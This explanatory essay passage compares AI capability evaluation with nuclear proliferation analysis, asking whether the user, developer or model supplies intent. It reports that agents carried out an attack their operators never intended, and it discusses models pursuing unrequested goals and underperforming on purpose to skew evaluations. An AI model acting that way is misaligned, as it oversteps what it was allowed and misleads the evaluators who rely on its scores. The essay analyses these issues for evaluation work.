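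### Whose intent counts

A government that enriches uranium also decides whether to build a bomb. With an AI model, the equivalent decisions may be made by the user, the developer or, in some circumstances, the model.

The user of a model is the closest match to a government that decides to build a nuclear weapon. The time in a capability claim starts when the user decides to make a weapon with the model's help. The claim should describe the user's resources and abilities, and the chance that someone makes that decision should be estimated separately. A developer can look for signs of bad intent and block the user only while the developer controls the weights.

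A developer's intentions for a model resemble the stated purpose of a civilian nuclear programme. OpenAI may sincerely want Astra to help people defend their networks, just as South Korea's government may want enrichment only for its power stations, but neither purpose limits what someone else could do with the capacity. The developer's intentions matter more for the safeguards, because the developer can strengthen or relax them.

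According to the Modern War Institute's essay, the nuclear age had nothing like the problem of making an AI system's aims match those of the people in charge. Even the doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War was a simple object without a will. Evaluators can take this difference into account without assuming that a model has wishes. Models sometimes pursue a goal in ways that nobody asked for, and evaluators can observe and count those cases.

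CSIS sensibly treats that tendency as separate from dangerous capability, because an obedient model can help a criminal and a disobedient one may be too weak to do much harm. OpenAI's agents showed both the tendency and the capability at Hugging Face, where they carried out an attack that their operators hadn't intended. In the form for a capability claim, the actor would be the agents themselves, and the starting point would be the access and tools that OpenAI had given them.

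Analysts have good reasons to estimate a state's nuclear capability separately from its intent. An analyst who misread Iran's leaders could still count the country's centrifuges correctly. Capability and intent are harder to separate in a model that might underperform on purpose, because its tendencies affect its score. An evaluator can report the two separately, but has to form some view of whether the model was trying before deciding how far to trust the capability score.
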